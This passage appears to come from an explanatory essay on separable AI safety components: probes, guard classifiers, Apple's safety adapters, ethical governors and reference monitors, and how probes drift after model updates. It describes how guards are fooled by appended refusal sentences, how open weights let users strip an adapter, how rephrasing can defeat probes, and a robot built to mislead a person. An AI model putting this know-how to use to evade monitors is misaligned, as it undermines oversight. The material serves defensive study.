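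A pointer to a concept could be a module in the functional sense if changing it redirected the model's aims and left its knowledge intact. Developers could then check whether someone had changed the pointer, but they would also need to know that it pointed to the right concept to begin with. A concept that is active when people flourish may be just as active when people only say they are flourishing, and a planner that searches for extreme cases is likely to find ones where people say it and it isn't true.

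The concept can also change after the check. Suppose a model's pointer selects "harm to people", and an insurance company then fine-tunes the model on thousands of claims in which harm always means a financial loss. The pointer might stay exactly the same while the concept it selects changes to fit stolen cars better than frightened children. To catch this, the developers would have to test how the whole model applies the concept, including in conversations unrelated to insurance.

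## Can a safety component be added to a model and audited on its own?

Developers can attach a safety module to a trained network instead of looking for one inside it. The most common kind is a *guard*, a separate classifier that reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks what it classes as harmful. A guard is an architectural module, and it comes close to being a functional one because switching it off leaves the main model unchanged. An auditor can test it on thousands of labelled conversations without running the main model.

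Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first. A probe costs far less because its input is the main model's activations, which the network has to compute anyway. Google's probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a guard, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain to the larger model reduced the error rate further, though the margin of error was wide. The findings have shaped probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

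*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines the two approaches. A probe screens every conversation, and a second stage, made of a probe and a separate classifier, checks whatever the first stage flags. On real traffic the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read everything. The probe and the separate classifier seemed to detect different signs of harm, so they worked better together than either did alone.

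A guard that reads text depends little on the main model, so it can protect a different model with little change. But a probe fits only the version of the network it was trained on, as Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*

### Disentangled safety adapters

Probes and guards can only raise an alarm. The adapters in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, from researchers at Apple, can also change what the model writes. The developer leaves the base model's weights alone and trains an adapter with its own parameters. The adapter reads the base model's activations but writes nothing back into the residual stream, so the base model's own calculations don't change. Its influence comes at the very end, when the system mixes two sets of scores for the next token:

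p = softmax[λ z(base) + (1 − λ) z(adapter)]

Here z(base) and z(adapter) are the scores from the base model and the adapter, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reply to a harmful request has only two plausible first words, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model scores "Sure" at 3 and "Sorry" at 1, while the adapter scores "Sure" at 0 and "Sorry" at 4. At λ = 1 the adapter has no effect, and the reply begins with "Sure" 88% of the time. At λ = 0.5 the mixed scores are 1.5 for "Sure" and 2.5 for "Sorry", so "Sorry" has a probability of 73%. At λ = 0 its probability is 98%. A developer can choose λ while the model is running, without retraining anything.

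The researchers first tested adapters as classifiers. Their best design was a miniature network that runs beside the base model and reads its activations at every layer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B as AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Small separate guard | Linear probe | Adapter | Full-size separate guard |
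|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Unsafe requests | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe replies | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| False statements in summaries | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The adapter added less than 1% to the base model's computation, compared with 100% for the full-size guard. With Mistral and Gemma as base models, the full-size guard was slightly better than the adapter on nearly every task. The small guard did worst on summaries, where the classifier has to compare a summary with its source, and using the base model's internal representations helped most on that task.

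The researchers used Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training, to test changing a model's answers. Results from an adapter working alone were disappointing. At its best setting, the improved miniature network cut the harmfulness score by 45% but also lowered the conversation score by 9%. A larger adapter, made by copying the base model's last two layers and retraining the copies, roughly matched ordinary safety training but still made conversation worse.

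Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers added a second adapter to classify each request. If this adapter classifies the request as safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers alone. Otherwise, the safety adapter takes over.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Conversation (out of 10) | Knowledge exam | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 51% | 0.58 | 15% |
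| Ordinary safety training | 6.37 | 46% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Miniature network, with classifier | 6.89 | 49% | 0.04 | 74% |
| Copied layers, with classifier | 7.07 | 50% | 0.11 | 55% |

These are good results for such small additions, but some of the miniature network's low harmfulness may be due to poor writing. The harmfulness test also gives low scores to unhelpful replies, and this adapter's writing got much worse at full strength.

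The design also leaves the most important decision to the classifier. If the classifier passes a harmful request as safe, the unprotected base model answers it, however well the safety adapter would have handled it. The researchers acknowledge that a badly tested classifier could make the system less safe. An audit of only the adapter, which writes the safe answers, would therefore miss the more critical component.

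### Guards that mistake refusal for safety

A guard can do well on its tests for the wrong reason. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues reported that many guards are more likely to classify a reply as harmless if it contains refusal language. The researchers added a short refusal sentence to replies labelled harmful and left the harmful content unchanged.

The popular guard WildGuard-7B initially caught 67% of the harmful replies. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of all the harmful replies, or more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences that did not refuse anything changed the verdict for less than 1%. Most of the nine guards tested showed the effect to some degree, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

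The training data is the likely cause. WildGuard's training set has 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard could therefore learn to look for an apology and ignore the rest of the reply. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies, including ones that explain a danger or offer other help, reacted to refusal sentences only slightly more than to the control sentences.

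Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by switching off a few attention heads and neurons. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful replies missed because of a refusal sentence fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before, so the shortcut could be partly separated from that ability.

The researchers found the fault, traced it to the data and mostly repaired it without involving any main model, which is one encouraging sign for separate audits. But they found it only because they suspected it. On a test set with the same pattern as the training data, the mistake would have raised the guard's score.

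### Ethical governors in robots

In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) designed a safety component to be added to a finished military robot, between its controller and its weapons. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It allows an attack only if no prohibition applies, at least one order requires it, and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's importance.

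In one simulation, a drone identified enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was allowed to attack. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because one of its rules protects cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counted as one. An inspector can read that rule in a single line of logic, which is a big advantage over a neural network.

The rule works only if the drone recognises the cemetery. The governor receives information such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" from other parts of the system, and Arkin and colleagues describe accurate target recognition as a major assumption of their research. If the drone's map shows the cemetery as a field, the governor will apply its rules correctly and still approve the attack.

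Another problem is that the same machinery can serve opposite ends. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built an "ethical layer" for a small humanoid robot that helps a person choose the correct one of two buttons. (A second robot played the person.) The layer lists five possible actions, predicts where the robot and the person would end up after each, and scores the results. The robot then takes the action with the highest score q. Three versions of one line produce three different robots:

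- Helpful: q = q(person)
- Competitive: q = q(robot)
- Aggressive: q = −q(person)

Suppose the person is walking towards the wrong button. The person's outcome scores 0.1 if the robot does nothing and 0.9 if it points to the correct button, so the helpful robot points. For the aggressive robot, the scores are −0.1 and −0.9, so it does nothing and lets the person lose. The aggressive robot did this in the experiment, and when the person was heading for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one. The competitive robot ignored the person and went to the correct button itself.

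All three robots predict people's behaviour equally well, so an auditor who tested only the predictions would approve all of them. The line that was changed determines their values. That line is easy to check in ordinary code, but a reversed sign in a neural component would be hard to find among thousands or billions of numbers. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their rules with a secure server before they could operate. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer and concluded that preventing misuse would take laws as well as engineering.

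### Three conditions from computer security

Computer security has an older account of what a separate safeguard needs. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, even if one of them was trying to steal secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

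1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always consults it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Developers can meet the second condition fairly easily for a guard outside the model, because the software that delivers replies can hold each one until the guard approves it. A region inside a transformer offers no such guarantee, because later layers can read the residual stream whether or not the region has written anything useful to it.

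Anderson adds that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. This applies to guards that work in stages. In an earlier two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute read everything and sent about 10% of the traffic to a stronger one. The first classifier was the only defence for the other 90%, so an audit would have to treat it as strictly as the stronger one. The same is true of the classifier that switches on Apple's safety adapter.

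Protection from tampering depends mostly on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access to a component and regularly check that its weights match those the auditors approved. If the company publishes the weights, any user can set λ to 1 and remove the adapter's influence. A separate adapter then has the same weakness as refusal that depends on a few components.

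The third condition is the hardest to meet. Anderson judged an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too big to verify, and a guard with eight billion parameters is much bigger. A linear probe is far smaller. On Qwen2.5-7B, the simplest classifier in the Apple experiments added 7,168 arithmetic operations to about seven trillion. But a person can read every weight in that probe and still not know what it detects, because each weight multiplies an activation that the rest of the network produced.

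Verification also needs a definition of the right answer. Anderson's monitor has one, a list of who may read which file. Nobody has a list of all harmful requests, so developers have to rely on testing. Modern testing can at least estimate how often a guard fails on a certain kind of request, but no number of passed tests rules out an unusual failure. Anderson went further and warned that if a team of experts fails to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown, which is too pessimistic about modern testing.

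A neural component can therefore satisfy the first two conditions in a well-run service, but at best part of the third. Anderson also had doubts about adding security to a system not designed for it, partly because the operating systems of the time performed many tasks on a user's behalf with their own checks turned off. A language model has a similar problem if a guard reads what the model writes to the user but not what it sends to its tools.

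The reference monitor also depends on the rest of the system to identify the user correctly. If a thief logs in with a colonel's password, the monitor will give the thief the colonel's permissions.

### The interface problem

A component that reads a network's activations similarly relies on those activations meaning what they did when the component was trained. Further training of the network can change what they mean.

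Duan measured how often this happens, using probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal in versions of Gemma and Qwen with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan froze the probes, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the probes again. After a model was compressed by storing its weights less precisely, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one in seven fine-tuned cases, AUC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

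The information itself had usually survived. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a different direction. Duan could often repair the old probe without new labels. The method is to run the same prompts through the old and new models, find a matrix A that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and apply the unchanged probe to the result:

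score = probe(A · h(new))

This restored enough performance to meet Duan's standard in all 111 cases that needed repair. But AUC measures only whether harmful examples score higher than harmless ones. A working guard also needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the threshold is 4. If an update raises every score by 2, AUC is still perfect because the order hasn't changed, but two of the three harmless requests now set off the alarm. If the update lowers every score by 3 instead, neither harmful request sets it off.

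Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real updates. They set thresholds so that probes would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with other published versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 comparisons would have met Duan's criteria.

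Converting the activations did not reliably solve this. With one of the two kinds of matrix that Shire and Kim tried, the false alarm rate was still far from its target in all 27 cases. A simpler repair, which worked better, is to run a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and move the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. This needs no new labels, but the developer also needs harmful examples to measure how many harmful requests the probe now misses.

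A guard that reads text has a more stable interface, because an English sentence means much the same whichever model wrote it. It can still receive text unlike anything in its training data. Probes have that problem too, even when the network hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and had to redesign the probes.

The effect on a whole system can be large even when the component is excellent. Suppose a component catches 99% of harmful cases in its own test, where every case comes with a clear signal. In use, the main network passes it a usable signal in only 90% of harmful cases. If the component catches none of the others, the system catches

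0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891

or 89.1%. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, the component's own test suggests that 100 will get through, and the real number is 1,090. Making the component perfect would only reduce this to 1,000, so the developer should work on the signal instead.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats the missing signals as a fixed 10% of cases, when someone who wants to cause harm can keep rephrasing a request until the signal disappears. The system may also not act on every alarm. If it acts on only 98% of the component's alarms, the share of harmful cases it stops falls further, to about 87.3%.

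### Which requirements can stand alone

Some safety requirements depend much less than others on what the main network understands. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat *capability control* as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment means getting a model to follow people's intentions and values, and the right behaviour often depends on context. Capability control sets hard limits that always apply, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user offers.

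Siddiqui and colleagues recommend applying such limits in the training data, the model's weights, and the software around the model, because none of the three is reliable alone. Removable knowledge modules would belong to the first two.

The distinction is useful because a developer can write down a hard limit without first describing everything the model should value. It is less useful for separating the mechanisms. The rule about pathogens applies regardless of context, but recognising that a reply breaks it may require knowing a good deal of biology and reading the rest of the conversation. The table applies the distinction to some typical requirements.

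| Requirement | What a separate component can do | What still depends on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Never make a payment without the user's approval | Block the payment tool until the user approves | Showing the user accurately what the payment is for |
| Never explain how to make a pathogen more lethal | Apply the same rule in every conversation | Recognising such an explanation in any form |
| Flag at most 1% of harmless requests | Meet the target for one version of the model | Keeping to it after an update |
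| Warn a user who is about to make a dangerous mistake | Very little | Noticing the mistake and explaining it well |

The payment rule is closest to Anderson's idea. Software can check it from the tool call alone, and it holds even if the model has misunderstood the user or followed an attacker's planted instructions. It is also an example of Li and Zhao's condition that an agent's actions must stay within the authority the user has granted. A list of granted permissions is very similar to the list a reference monitor checks.

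A separate guard can block a bad reply, but it can't supply a warning that the main model left out. This limits what a separate component can do for values, because much of what values produce is help, honesty or care that nobody explicitly asked for.

### What tests of the whole system add

A test of the component alone starts with the component's input, but a test of the whole system has to start with what a user or a web page sends to the model and end with what the system does. Developers also need to record what happens at each step in between. In the example above, the final figure of 89.1% would show that something was wrong, but only a separate count of usable signals would show that the component was not the cause.

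Whole-system tests can also reveal that a component has too little information. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. Both missed some harmful exchanges because the reply only made sense alongside the message. When Cunningham and colleagues used a single classifier that read both together, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The counts were small (13 in 695,000 attempts with separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the single one), but the result fits the argument that judging harm needs context. Reading the extra context increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by about 50%.

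Before relying on a component, developers can run it on real traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this to measure how often the newer system flagged conversations. Such a trial shows how the component handles ordinary requests that no test designer would have thought of, but it reveals little about rare attacks, so they also had people spend over 1,700 hours trying to defeat the complete system. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

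Those results apply only to the versions tested. After an update, the developer has to measure false alarms and missed harms again at the threshold in use. Duan found that it is partly possible to predict which probes an update will damage, which would help a developer decide what to check first, but warns against replacing testing with the prediction.

Testing the system with the component switched off is also useful, because it shows what happens when the component misses a harmful request. Zephyr-7B gave safe answers to only 15% of harmful requests without its adapter, so most misses would have led to a harmful answer. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests by itself, and its failures are unrelated to the component's, only about a tenth of misses would lead to a harmful answer. Whether the failures are unrelated also needs testing, because a probe that reads the main model's activations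 may well miss the same requests that the main model fails to recognise as harmful.
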